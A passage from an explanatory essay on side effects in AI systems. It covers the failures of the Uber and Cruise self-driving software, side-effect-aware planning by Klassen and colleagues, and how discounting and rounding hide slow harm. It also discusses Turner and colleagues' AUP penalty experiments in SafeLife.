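The software never settled on the label "pedestrian" for her, and none of the paths it predicted crossed the road. With each new label, it predicted that she would stay still or move along a lane with the traffic. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the design assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only if they were near a crosswalk. The software could still have predicted a crossing from her measured speed, but only if it had kept labelling her as a pedestrian. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the wrong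 labels to the lack of a crosswalk. But its description of the design links crosswalks only to goals, and its later analysis lists the wrong labels and the missing goal as separate failures.

Uber knew that people crossed the road away from crosswalks. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators had reported encountering such pedestrians, and operator training included motorised dummies that moved into the road.

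The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. The car had slowed slightly by then, but only for a right turn further on. The software then delayed braking for one second, because Uber had built in a delay for fear of false alarms. It was also designed not to brake hard if that could only soften a collision, not prevent it, so after the delay it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

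The software's misrepresentation of the pedestrian was one of several causes. A television show had been streaming on the operator's phone throughout the trip, and the NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

### Why the penalty would have stayed at zero

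For more than four of the 5.6 seconds after the first detection, the software predicted no contact with the object. The hypothetical penalty would have been zero during that time, so weighting it more heavily would not have slowed the car.

The penalty might have made things slightly worse 1.5 seconds before impact. The software now represented the woman as a stationary object partly in the car's lane and planned to pass her on the right. A penalty based on that prediction would have favoured this manoeuvre over driving straight on. But she was walking from left to right, so the car would have steered towards where she was about to be.

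By the time the penalty rose above zero, it was too late for the car to stop within Uber's limits. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase the braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. By rough arithmetic from the recorded speeds, a stop under those limits took about 42 metres. The car was about 48 metres from the point of impact 2.5 seconds before the collision, and about 28 metres away at 1.5 seconds. If it had started braking at 1.2 seconds, without the delay, it would still have hit the woman at about 35 mph. Braking could no longer prevent a collision, so a penalty that merely counted collisions would have gone back to zero. Only a penalty that measured the force of the impact would have favoured braking.

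In Tempe, the software labeled a woman a bicycle and used that label to predict where she would go. The penalty would have been based on that mistaken prediction, even though it treats all objects alike.

A heavy enough penalty that allowed for uncertainty would have slowed the car in time if the software had given even a small probability to a path across the road. The software generated several possible paths for each object, but nothing in its goals led it to include that one. The repeated changes of label were also a warning that something was wrong. A designer could have made the car slow down for any object whose label kept changing, but would have had to think of that rule in advance.

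### Twenty feet in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk at Fifth and Market Streets and threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane. Cruise (2024) released a report on the accident by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultants Exponent. Koopman (2024) explains that much of the lawyers' part covers who knew what and who told whom, while Exponent investigated the technical root cause.

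The first impact was probably unavoidable. The woman landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, and Exponent calculated that the software would have had to order braking by that moment to stop in time. The car began braking 0.25 seconds before contact and hit her at 18.6 mph. The software had compared the paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian with the car's route, but not with each other, so it did not account for a possible collision between them. Exponent counts this omission as a contributing factor but concludes that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too.

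The car stopped 1.78 seconds after contact, then drove forward about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, with the woman underneath. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software "inaccurately characterized the collision as a lateral collision", meaning one at the side of the car. Its response depended partly on where the car had been hit, and in this case it made the car try to pull over out of traffic instead of staying where it was. The car was already in the outermost lane and had nowhere to pull over to, but the software's map mislabelled the edge of the lane.

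Exponent also found that the changing label did not affect the response in this case, because after a collision the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a pedestrian. But the software recorded the woman's position incorrectly, which contributed to the false finding of a side collision. Her feet and lower legs stayed visible in a side camera until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs while she was under the car, but it did not classify or track them.

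Once the car had stopped, staying still was an obvious baseline for a penalty. Because the software had not recorded anyone under the car, pulling over would appear to change only the car's position, so the predicted damage and the penalty would both be zero. A broader penalty that also counted delays to traffic behind the stopped car could even have favoured pulling over, much as the undamaged floor made the route through the camp look better. Cruise had designed the car's response after a collision to reduce disruption as well as safety risks.

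Her body did affect something the software represented. About 3.8 seconds after contact, her body resisted the car's movement enough to trigger the traction control. The left rear wheel's rotation then diverged from the other wheels' rotation, and at 5.8 seconds the software entered a fault state that ordered an immediate stop. The car came to rest at 8.8 seconds. A penalty on the car's loss of ability, such as AUP, might have registered the same fault, but only after the car had begun to drag her.

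People had better evidence than the software that chose the manoeuvre did. A contractor at the scene photographed a trail of blood, and the car's full video showed the dragging. But Cruise was slow to use this evidence. Just after midnight, its communications staff drafted a statement that the car had stopped immediately after the impact. More than 100 employees had learned otherwise before Cruise met with regulators and city officials later that day. Quinn Emanuel criticised the company for not pointing out the dragging at its first meetings with regulators.

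### Undetected, misclassified or dropped

If the sensors never detect a person, the state has no entry for that person and the penalty is zero. Changing the penalty formula cannot fix this, because the car needs sensors that cover the place where the person is. This did not happen in either accident. Uber's radar detected the woman in Tempe from about 350 feet away, and Cruise's software was predicting the path of the pedestrian in San Francisco before the Nissan hit her.

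In Tempe, Uber's software represented an object at the woman's position but labeled it wrongly and predicted the wrong path for it. The software kept detecting her in places it had not predicted, but each time it changed her label, it disregarded the earlier positions that would have revealed her direction.

In San Francisco, the software lost track of a person who was already in its model. People do not disappear when a car hits them, so a designer could require the software to keep a person in its model until the sensors find her somewhere safe. Cars might then block the road for people who have already walked away. Uber accepted the opposite risk, braking too late for a real person, when it delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

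### What the companies changed

| Change | What it altered |
|---|---|
| Uber made crossing away from a crosswalk a possible goal for pedestrians | added an option that the model had lacked |
| Uber kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed | altered the prediction |
| Uber ended the one-second delay and allowed hard braking to soften a collision | altered the response, which still depends on a predicted collision |
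| Uber left Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes switched on | added a second system that does not use Uber's model |
| Uber put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention and tested at no more than 25 mph | added rules that do not depend on the model |
| Cruise updated its collision detection software | altered the response after a collision, by a method it did not describe |
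| Cruise paused its driverless fleet | removed the risk without changing the model |

Uber replayed the Tempe crash in a simulation with software from September 2018, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the company's results. The new software labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and started to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact. The test included other software changes, so it does not show how much the new goal or the retained positions helped on their own.

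Volvo's system offers a better test of protection from outside the model. Uber had switched it off during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations on the woman's movements. Automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before impact, and in 17 of the variations it slowed the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a British research centre also tested a standard car of the same model on a closed course. The car either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it. Volvo's system also had to recognise a pedestrian, but it did not rely on Uber's labels or predicted paths.

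Less information is available about Cruise's repair. Cruise stated in its recall filing that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. In the filing, it did not explain whether the update locates people more accurately or makes the car stay put in more cases, and it did not mention the wrong lane edge in the map. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, ten million miles of driving might give engineers only one example to learn from, or none.

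## A truck that leaks oil: wildlife and slow environmental damage

A truck can deliver goods without representing the animals that live along its route, whereas a self-driving car has to represent pedestrians to do its job. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) presents a small planning problem with such a truck. The paper specifies the truck's model completely, so we can delete one part and work out what the truck would do without it.

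The truck, a beaver and a raccoon share a grid with some walls. The truck has to reach a factory. It leaks oil onto every cell it touches, and the animals cannot enter an oily cell. The beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and the raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, its trail of oil cuts the animals off from all three places. But the truck can clean as many as three cells on the way.

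### Three ways to score a plan

The model uses STRIPS, a standard format for planning problems, which describes a situation with yes-or-no variables called fluents. One fluent might record whether the truck is in a certain cell, and another whether that cell has oil on it. Each action lists the fluents that must be true before an agent can take it, the fluents it makes true and the fluents it makes false. All other fluents keep their values. A plan is a sequence of actions that makes every fluent in the goal true. The truck's goal mentions only the factory, so an ordinary planner can produce a plan that leaves oil anywhere.

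Klassen and colleagues keep the goal as it is and choose among the plans that achieve it, using one of three scores:

- **Fluents changed.** The planner counts the fluents that end up with a different value from the one they started with, unless the goal asked for the change.
- **Goals blocked.** The designer lists goals that other agents may have. The planner counts those that an agent could have reached at the start but cannot reach after the plan.
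- **Policies blocked.** A policy is a rule that tells an agent which action to take in each situation. The planner counts the cases in which an agent can no longer reach its goal by following its usual policy, even if another way is open.

Suppose the truck cleans cells so that the beaver can still reach the tree, and the raccoon can still reach the fountain but only by a new path. This plan blocks one goal, the beaver's wood, but it blocks two policies because the raccoon's usual path no longer works. The designer can also weight goals by how likely or important they are.

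To find the best plan, the researchers convert each problem into one where actions can carry penalties. After the truck reaches the factory, the planner must tick off every item on the list. This adds no penalty for an undamaged item and a penalty equal to the item's weight for a damaged one. Driving adds no penalty, so the planner would choose any detour, however long, to save one goal. With an ordinary impact penalty, the planner would weigh the detour against the damage.

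Unlike AUP, the two scores for other agents count losses that don't affect the planning agent. In an example from Klassen and colleagues, a tall robot puts an object on a high shelf that it can reach but shorter agents can't.

All three scores use the starting state as the baseline. That choice made the agent in the sushi restaurant interfere with a customer's meal, but it causes no such problem here. Classical planning assumes that only the planning agent changes anything, so if the truck had done nothing, the world would have stayed in its starting state.

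### What the planner found

| Objective | Fluents changed | Policies blocked | Goals blocked | Total computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the factory | 17 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 s |
| Change the fewest fluents | 13 | 3 | 3 | 21.0 s |
| Block the fewest policies | not reported | 1 | not reported | 7.1 s |
| Block the fewest goals | not reported | not reported | 1 | 38.6 s |

The plan that changed the fewest fluents did not help the animals. It made four fewer changes than the ordinary plan but still blocked every goal, because the score weights a cell the beaver needs the same as one no animal will ever visit. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)*, by Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, describes another test, in which robots paint floor tiles and cannot stand on a painted tile. In one version, the plan with the fewest changes altered two fluents, compared with six for the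 ordinary plan, but it blocked another robot's goal that the ordinary plan had left open.

Protecting policies worked well for the wildlife. A plan that makes a goal unreachable also blocks every policy for reaching it, so a plan that blocks only one policy can make at most one of the three goals unreachable. This plan therefore did as well at protecting goals as the plan designed for that purpose, and it took less than a fifth of the time to compute.

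The computing times matter because the obvious way to fix an omitted feature is to enlarge the model. Klassen and colleagues took a problem about moving crates and added two irrelevant copies of every object except the agents. Ordinary planning still took 0.4 seconds, but the total time rose from 7.9 to 213.3 seconds for minimizing changed fluents, from 6.6 to 209.6 for minimizing blocked policies, and from 17.1 to 102.2 for minimizing blocked goals. They attribute the increase to their software, which lists every possible combination of action and object before it starts, and expect that a better method could avoid some of it.

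### Deleting the oil

If the designer never thought of the oil, the model has no oil fluents. In that model, driving changes only the truck's position, and the animals can enter any cell that the truck has left. Every route ends with the truck at the factory, so every route changes the same fluents, and the parked truck blocks the same animals whichever route it took. The direct route therefore gets the same score as the most careful one under all three objectives. If the designer breaks ties by distance, the planner will always choose the direct route.

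The model also no longer gives the truck any reason to clean. If the model still had a fluent for the use of cleaning fluid, the objective of changing the fewest fluents would count cleaning as a side effect and discourage it.

Other omissions affect the objectives differently:

| Missing from the model or list | Fewest fluents changed | Fewest goals or policies blocked |
|---|---|---|
| the oil fluents | no penalty for oil | no penalty for oil |
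| the rule that animals cannot enter oily cells | still penalises oil | no penalty for oil |
| the beaver's goals | still penalises oil | protects only the raccoon |

Counting changed fluents requires a variable for the oil but no knowledge of what oil does to animals. The other two objectives let the agent identify which oily cells matter, but only if the designer has included the animals, their goals and the effect of oil on their movements. Klassen and colleagues warn that a robot that protects a chosen set of goals could disrupt the environment further and block goals outside the set. The truck can clean only three cells, so if it cleans a path for the raccoon, it may be unable to clean the cells the beaver needs. Klassen and colleagues also acknowledge that their method needs a representation rich enough to make the relevant distinctions, such as whether a vase is broken.

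### Models that learn their own vocabulary

Engineers have usually written planning models by hand, together with the goals. The position paper *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* (Klassen, McIlraith and Muise, 2022) considers what may happen when planners use models learned from data instead. The people who set the goal may then not know which variables the model contains or what they refer to. Because they did not build the model, they have also had less reason to think about what could go wrong, and may expect the planner to fill in the gaps with common sense. They are therefore more likely to leave something important out of the goal.

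A learned model meant for general use could also help, because it may have a very large vocabulary, including fluents for things its user never considered. A planner could then predict that a route will break a vase and look for another route, even if the user never mentioned vases. Similarly, a model trained on many kinds of driving might include oil on the road because oil makes tyres slip. The fewest-fluents objective would then count the truck's oil, even if nobody had thought about beavers.

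This works only if the learning process finds the right vocabulary. A system that learns its fluents from images may keep only the distinctions that help with its training task. Klassen and colleagues point out that a person cannot directly forbid a side effect that the model's vocabulary cannot express. They distinguish this from the case where the vocabulary can express the side effect but the model wrongly predicts that it is impossible. A user may then explicitly forbid the damage and still get a plan that causes it. They therefore call for systems to learn more of an action's effects than any one task requires.

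Their definition of a side effect also changed between the two papers. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* defines it as a change in the state, so a truck modeled without oil fluents has no oily side effects by definition. In the position paper, it is a change in the real world, and they no longer assume that the model and the world agree.

A larger vocabulary doesn't determine which changes matter. If a learned model has a thousand fluents for the positions of leaves and one for the oil on the beaver's path, an objective that counts changes will penalize disturbing two leaves more than oiling the path. Scores based on other agents' goals avoid this, but someone has to supply the goals. Klassen and colleagues wrote them by hand in their experiments and suggest that future systems could learn them from data. To work around gaps in the model, they also describe a planner that offers several different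 plans for a person to choose from. Someone who knew about the leak could then reject the direct route if the planner had offered an alternative.

### Later work on other agents

The same group has since extended the approach from planning to reinforcement learning. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) gives an agent an extra reward when it finishes its task, based on how well others can expect to do from the state it leaves behind. The agent needs only a set of functions that assign a value to each state, and a probability for each function. It doesn't need to know how many others there are or what actions they can take. But like AUP's auxiliary goals, these functions can't distinguish a clean path from an oily one unless the agent's model represents the oil.

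*Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) added changes in what other people know or believe to the harms covered by the earlier work. In one simulation, a robot can take a short cut across a kitchen by knocking over a "Wet Floor" sign. A person who comes in later cannot see that the floor is wet, and slips. The robot knocked over the sign when it ignored the person, and also when it assumed the person could see everything. It walked around the sign when it took account of what the person could observe. The robot's model included the wet floor in all three cases, but in the first two it left out the person's ignorance of it.

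*Being Considerate as a Pathway* (2024) applies this concern for other agents to pluralistic alignment, the problem of making AI systems serve people whose values differ. These extensions let an agent consider a wider range of effects, but the experiments in the 2022 and 2023 papers don't test what happens when the model lacks a variable for the damage.

### Harm that arrives late

Even a model that includes every relevant variable may give almost no weight to slow damage. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that the side effects of recommender and decision-support systems may not be immediate, and mention effects on the climate, human health and cognitive ability.

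Suppose the truck's oil takes years to seep into a spring where the beaver drinks. In the STRIPS model, a fluent changes only when an agent acts, so the model cannot represent oil that keeps seeping after everyone has stopped acting. A designer could list the polluted spring as an immediate effect of driving, but would have to know about the seepage first. The scores for blocked goals and policies also cover only what another agent could do immediately after the truck's plan ends, which Klassen and colleagues call "somewhat myopic".

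Agents that use reinforcement learning can represent seepage as a gradual process, but most of them discount the future. If the discount factor is 0.97 per step, a loss of 100 that arrives after 200 steps counts as

$$100\times 0.97^{200}\approx 0.23$$

The agent would accept that loss for any immediate gain above 0.23. An agent that looks only 50 steps ahead would not count the loss at all. The table shows how a loss of 100 shrinks under different discount factors.

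| Discount factor per step | Loss after 200 steps | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.23 | practically zero |
| 0.99 | 13.4 | 0.004 |
| 0.996 | 44.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.999 | 81.9 | 36.8 |
| 1 (no discounting) | 100 | 100 |

The length of a step matters as much as the discount factor. For a truck that makes one decision per second, 200 steps last just over three minutes. A harm one year away would keep half its weight only if the discount factor were about 0.99999998.

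Discounting can also reward an agent for delaying harm instead of preventing it. With a discount factor of 0.97, postponing a loss by 23 steps halves its weight, so a truck might seal its oil in a drum that will rust through later. Alamdari and colleagues describe a related problem with their own method. The agent's effect on others counts only when it finishes, so it may put off finishing. They prove that the best policy will still finish if there is no discounting, every step is penalized and some policy is certain to finish.

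### A well that runs dry one centimetre at a time

Slow damage can also disappear through rounding, even without discounting. For example, an agent might control the irrigation pumps on a farm. Pumping lowers the groundwater by 4 cm a year, and the village well will run dry in 50 years, when the water has fallen by 2 metres. The agent's model records the water's depth to the nearest 10 cm, so a year's pumping can appear to have no effect.

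At the start, the water is 20.0 metres below the surface. The model predicts a depth of 20.04 metres after a year of pumping, which it rounds to 20.0. It also predicts 20.0 if the pumps stay off, so the penalty for pumping is zero. After two years of pumping, the water is at 20.08 metres and the gauge reads 20.1. The agent then compares pumping with waiting, starting from 20.1, and both predictions again round to the same figure. The penalty stays at zero every year until the well is dry.

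Looking further ahead does not help if the model rounds after each year. It could simulate all 50 years and still predict a final depth of 20.0 metres. If it rounded only the final figure, it would predict the full fall of 2 metres. Even a model that predicted two years at once would predict a fall, because 8 cm rounds to 10 cm.

In this case, the agent's own observations could reveal the mistake. The gauge reading drops by 10 cm every two or three years, but the model never predicted a change. An agent that learned from these readings might expect a 40% chance of a 10 cm drop in each year of pumping, or 4 cm a year on average. The penalty would then include the full expected loss, if the agent also learned that the water stays level when the pumps are off. The AI's uncertainty about the population had the same effect in the flooded town example.

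### Remedies for slow damage

When the model can predict a harm but the agent doesn't plan far enough ahead to see it, the most direct remedy is a longer planning horizon. However, errors accumulate over more steps. If a model has an independent 99% chance of predicting each step correctly, it has only a 13% chance of getting 200 steps in a row right. Some slow processes are easier to forecast than this suggests, because they depend mostly on totals. To predict the water level in 50 years, the irrigation agent needs to know roughly how much water it will pump in total, but not when it will switch on each pump.

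Designers can also reduce or remove discounting. Klassen and colleagues used no discounting in their kitchen experiments, which worked because each task came to an end. In a task that never ends, the total reward can grow without limit under every policy, so the agent can no longer compare policies by their totals. A designer might discount only the task reward and not the penalty, but the agent's decisions may then change over time. Suppose an action at step 100 will earn 10 and carries a penalty of 5 for later damage. With a discount factor of 0.97, the reward is worth only 0.48 at the start, so the agent plans not to take the action. At step 100, the reward is worth the full 10, so the agent takes the action.

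It is often more practical to penalise something that changes quickly and gives early warning of the damage. A designer worried about the spring could penalise each litre of oil leaked, and the designer of the irrigation system could penalise pumping more water than the rain replaces. The agent then receives the penalty within its planning horizon and before discounting reduces it. The penalty should reflect the full eventual harm, so if each litre will cause a loss of 100, the designer should set it at 100 per litre now, not 0.23.

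An early indicator also has to keep a running total. The fewest-fluents objective compares only the beginning and end of a plan, so it doesn't count oil that leaks from the truck and is wiped up before the plan ends, even if some has already soaked into the ground. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tests planning by language models and adds a counter to the planning model to record the dangers triggered during a plan. A plan fails the safety test if the counter is above zero at the end. A similar counter could add up leaks, but somebody would first have to define a leak as a danger.

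Choosing an indicator requires knowing how the damage happens. If the designer penalises leaked oil but not leaked coolant, the truck may be able to lower its penalty by running its engine in a way that leaks less oil but loses coolant. An indicator can also be too broad and penalise leaks on a sealed floor, from which nothing can reach the spring.

*Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) presents methods for planning when some condition must never become true. As the planner searches, it learns to recognise states from which the forbidden condition is inevitable, so it can reject them before the condition occurs. This could save a designer from having to identify every point of no return. But the planner would not reject a state because a leak made pollution likely but not inevitable, and it could not learn to avoid polluting the spring from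 a model that has no variable for the spring.

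## SafeLife: a penalty computed from a learned one-number summary

The truck's planner could protect the beaver only because its designers had written variables for oil and animals. In a 2020 experiment using the computer game SafeLife, an agent learned from pictures to summarize its world as a single number. A penalty based on that number still led the agent to break fewer things that nobody had told it to protect. This is the best experimental evidence that a crude representation can help protect things nobody listed.

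### The game and its score

Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Under the rules in their paper *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, a live cell with fewer than two or more than three dies, and every other cell stays as it is. A square block of four live cells lasts indefinitely if nothing disturbs it, because each cell has three live neighbours. If an agent removes two of the cells and leaves, the remaining two die because each has only one live neighbour.

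The agent can move around the grid and create or destroy cells next to it. In some levels it earns three points for each live cell it adds to a blue target area, and in others one point for each red cell it removes. Many levels also contain green patterns that have no effect on the reward. These are often fragile and close to the targets, so a careless agent destroys them. The agent can even do damage by standing still, because the eight cells around it can't come to life or die.

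The side-effect score measures damage to the green cells. It compares their positions at the end of an episode with where they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Each change to a cell has a weight, and the score is the smallest total weight of changes that would turn one arrangement into the other. Shifting a cell by $d$ squares has a weight of $\tanh(d/5)$, which is 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five. Destroying a cell has a weight of 1, so destroying a block of four adds 4 to the score. In levels with random elements, the score uses average positions over 1,000 successive boards, since a single board could differ by chance.

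Agents must not learn from this score, which is for evaluation only according to Weights & Biases, a company that hosts a later version of the benchmark. Wainwright and Eckersley say it would be cheating to penalise an agent specifically for touching green cells, because real side effects are too numerous to list. The agent's reward therefore leaves out the green patterns, although they are still visible on the board.

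Wainwright and Eckersley first trained agents on reward alone. Side effects fell by 30–50% early on, as the agents learned to concentrate on their task, but did not fall further as they became more efficient. A penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state helped in levels where nothing moved by itself, but did badly in levels with spawners, which create yellow cells at random. Agents with this penalty tended to destroy a spawner rather than let it fill an empty area with cells.

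### Building the penalty

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, applied AUP to SafeLife. The earlier experiments in *Conservative Agency* had used worlds with a few dozen states and goals that gave each state a random reward. SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent would need far too much experience to learn how well it could achieve such a goal. Turner and colleagues had the agent produce a simpler goal for itself in four stages:

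1. The agent takes 100,000 random steps, divided equally among eight boards, and stores what it sees.
2. A pair of neural networks called an autoencoder trains on the stored screens. The encoder compresses each screen to one number, and the decoder tries to rebuild the screen from that number. Training makes the rebuilt screens as accurate as possible.
3. The agent treats the encoder's number as a reward. Over the next million steps, it learns a value function, which estimates how much of this reward it could collect after each possible action.
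4. The agent trains on the game for 3.9 million steps. Its reward is now the game's reward minus the AUP penalty, which depends on how far the value of each action differs from the value of doing nothing.

The researchers did not choose what the number would represent. They needed only one auxiliary goal, whereas *Conservative Agency* needed about five in a small test world.

They increased the penalty's weight steadily from 0.001 to 0.1 during the last stage. This reverses the advice in *Conservative Agency* to start with a heavy penalty and lower it. In SafeLife, a heavy penalty at the start could teach the agent to stand still before it had learned its task.

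The part of the agent that chose actions received a window of 25 by 25 cells centred on the agent, in the game's internal codes. The encoder instead received a picture of the game, originally 350 by 350 pixels in colour, which the researchers shrank by averaging nearby pixels and converted to greyscale. If an equally bright pattern of another colour replaced a green one in the same position, the encoder's number would therefore not change, but the side-effect score would include the loss.

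### Results on four tasks

Turner and colleagues compared this agent with one that used the same training algorithm, PPO, but had no penalty.

| Task | What the level contains | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | blue targets to fill, some green patterns | slightly higher | 27.8% |
| prune-still-easy | red cells to remove, some green patterns | about the same | about 75% |
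| append-still | blue targets to fill, more green patterns | lower | 63% |
| append-spawn | blue targets to fill, some green patterns, spawners | 111% | 39% |

The penalty reduced side effects on every task, and the agent also earned more reward on two of them. The researchers adjusted their settings only on append-still-easy, so the other three tasks are a fairer test. On those three, side effects fell by between a quarter and about three-fifths.

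*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* evaluated each agent on the boards it had trained on, so these figures do not show how it would behave on new boards. The results also varied a good deal between sets of boards, as Turner acknowledges in his blog post of the same title. In the published reviews from NeurIPS 2020, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, one referee noted large overlaps between the results of the different methods. Another considered the work a proof of concept, but still a very significant one.

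The researchers also tried replacing the encoder with a random projection, a randomly weighted sum of the brightness values in the shrunken picture. This made no difference to reward or side effects on prune-still-easy, and was slightly worse than the encoder on append-still. On append-spawn, the task with spawners, it matched the encoder's reward and removed 48% of the side effects, against 61% for the encoder, so most of the benefit on that task did not require a learned summary.

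The other comparison was a penalty on any cell that differed from its starting value. It protected the green patterns better than the encoder-based penalty did on prune-still-easy and append-still. Nothing on those boards changed without the agent, so the penalty was close to the score used in the test. But the agent trained with it earned less reward than the AUP agent on all four tasks, and usually earned none on append-spawn. It received the same penalty for moving a crate as for wedging one in a corner, while AUP gave only a small penalty for moves that the agent could easily reverse.

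So a crude measure of change applied to a complete record of the cells often protected more than a better measure applied to a crude summary. AUP's main advantage was that it let the agent pursue its task.

### How one number can register a broken pattern

The researchers' algorithm compressed a whole screen to one number only to define what the auxiliary goal rewarded. The network that learned to pursue that goal received the observation itself, so it could use details of the board to predict how the number would change. The compression was therefore less drastic than treating every situation as the same state.

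Two boards can have the same number now but offer different futures. Suppose that the number is 0.4 whether or not the agent breaks a green pattern. If the pattern survives, the agent could raise the number to 0.7 on the next step and keep it there. If the pattern breaks, the agent could reach only 0.5. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.97, the difference in total future reward is

$$0.97\times\frac{0.7-0.5}{1-0.97}\approx 6.5$$

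At the final weight of 0.1, the agent would lose 0.65 points for breaking the pattern, about two-thirds of the reward for removing a red cell. These values are invented, but they show how a penalty can account for damage that doesn't change the summary at first.

Turner and colleagues suspect that breaking patterns makes many goals harder to achieve, and that it will therefore usually affect even a single goal chosen almost at random. Turner relied on this correlation when he proposed AUP, and SafeLife provides some evidence for it in a much larger environment than before. The success of the random projection on append-spawn also fits this explanation.

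The penalty may also have helped in other ways. The agent learned append-still-easy faster once the penalty began, so the researchers suggested that the penalty might also have guided it towards its task. On append-spawn, its episodes were only 67% as long as those of the unpenalised agent, so it had less time to do damage. Shorter episodes cannot explain every result, because on append-still the penalised agent's episodes were longer, at about 780 steps against 472, and it still caused fewer side effects. A further test with equally large penalties unrelated to the board would show how much of the improvement came from general caution.

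The encoder's training may also have favoured the green patterns. Recording something that looks the same on every screen does little to improve an autoencoder's output, because the decoder can learn to draw it without that information. Random exploration in SafeLife frequently breaks green patterns, so the stored screens show them both intact and damaged. A robot exploring a factory at random might never damage the boiler, in which case training would do little to make its encoder record the boiler's condition. If the robot did damage the boiler while exploring, the harm would come before there was any penalty to prevent it. One NeurIPS referee doubted that a long period of random exploration would be practical in more realistic settings.

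The experiment answers part of the objection about omitted features by showing that a penalty can protect something that appears in neither the reward nor a list of things to preserve. A designer who forgot to mention the green patterns would still have got an agent that broke fewer of them. But the agent had the information it needed to predict the damage, because the patterns appeared on the screen, consisted of the same kind of cells that it handled in its task and followed the same rules. The camp beside the delivery route is a harder case because the model has no information about it.

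The penalty also affected the agent only through training. The trained agent chose its moves without calculating a penalty, so if it met an unfamiliar kind of object, it would get no signal that it was causing damage. In a note added later to his blog post, Turner rejects his earlier description of rewards as goals and instead describes reward as something that shapes an AI system during training. This view makes it less certain that habits learned around green patterns would extend to other fragile things.

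### Longer summaries

The one-number summary worked well, and Turner and colleagues tested whether a longer one would work better. On append-still-easy, they compared latent representations (the encoder's compressed descriptions) containing 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers. They trained agents on sets of 8, 16 or 32 boards, and also with a new board in every episode.

For most training set sizes, agents with longer summaries caused more side effects. The researchers link this to learning, since goals based on longer summaries were harder to learn in their data. A badly learned value function misestimates what each action changes, which makes the penalty wrong too. However, when every board was new, an agent with a 16-number summary caused far fewer side effects than the unpenalised agent and earned at least as much reward. With a single number, reward fell as the variety of boards increased, perhaps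 because one number could not describe so many boards. Even the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than no penalty, whatever the number of boards.

Agents with four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than agents with one. This surprised the researchers, because extra goals had reduced side effects in *Conservative Agency*. Raising the final weight to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher weights made it stop moving.

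These results show that adding detail to a summary can weaken a penalty if the agent cannot learn what follows from the detail. They do not show that an agent with a poorer model of the world is safer. When the summary had several numbers, the researchers combined them with random positive weights into one auxiliary reward, so an agent with 64 numbers was protecting its ability to increase one mixture of them, rather than 64 separate quantities.

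The length of the summary also did not affect how much of the board the agent could observe, and the green cells were on the screen in every version. A NeurIPS referee pointed out that longer summaries and badly learned value functions occurred together, so the experiment could not separate their effects. To find out what happens when a model omits a feature, researchers could erase the green cells from everything used to compute the penalty and check whether the agent still spared any.

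### Damage beyond the window

Turner and colleagues warn that an agent's auxiliary values may not capture its effects on distant parts of the world. They also note that nobody had yet tested AUP in environments that an agent could only partly observe.

Tests on SafeLife's standard boards would reveal little about this problem. The boards are 26 by 26 cells, and an agent that leaves one side comes back on the opposite side. A 25 by 25 window centred on the agent would miss only the most distant row and column, or 51 of the 676 cells. If the boards in the 2020 experiment were about this size, there was almost nowhere for damage to happen outside the agent's view.

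On a larger board, the agent could cause harm outside its window. On a board of 100 by 100 cells, for example, the same window would cover about 6% of the area. While removing red cells, the agent might accidentally leave behind a glider, a group of five live cells that travels one square diagonally every four steps. The glider could leave the window and, about 160 steps later, hit a green pattern 40 squares along the diagonal from where it started.

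Suppose that the glider, while still on the screen, changes the agent's ability to pursue its auxiliary goal by 0.3. At a weight of 0.1, the penalty for releasing it is 0.03. The penalty would be the same if there were no green pattern in the glider's path, so it does not measure the harm to the pattern. Increasing the weight would discourage the agent from releasing gliders in general, including harmless ones, but would not make it choose a direction in which the glider hits nothing.

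Letting the agent and the encoder see the whole board would solve only part of the problem. Discounting at 0.97 per step shrinks a loss 160 steps away to less than 1% of its full value, so the agent would also need a longer planning horizon. If the agent later walked over to the damaged pattern, it could observe the loss, but by then the damage would be part of the baseline.

An agent could still learn to avoid releasing gliders if its work often took it to places they had damaged. Distant harm is hardest to learn about when the agent has no reason to go where the harm occurs, as when a factory's smoke drifts over a village that the factory's robots never visit.

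### Attempts to extend the method

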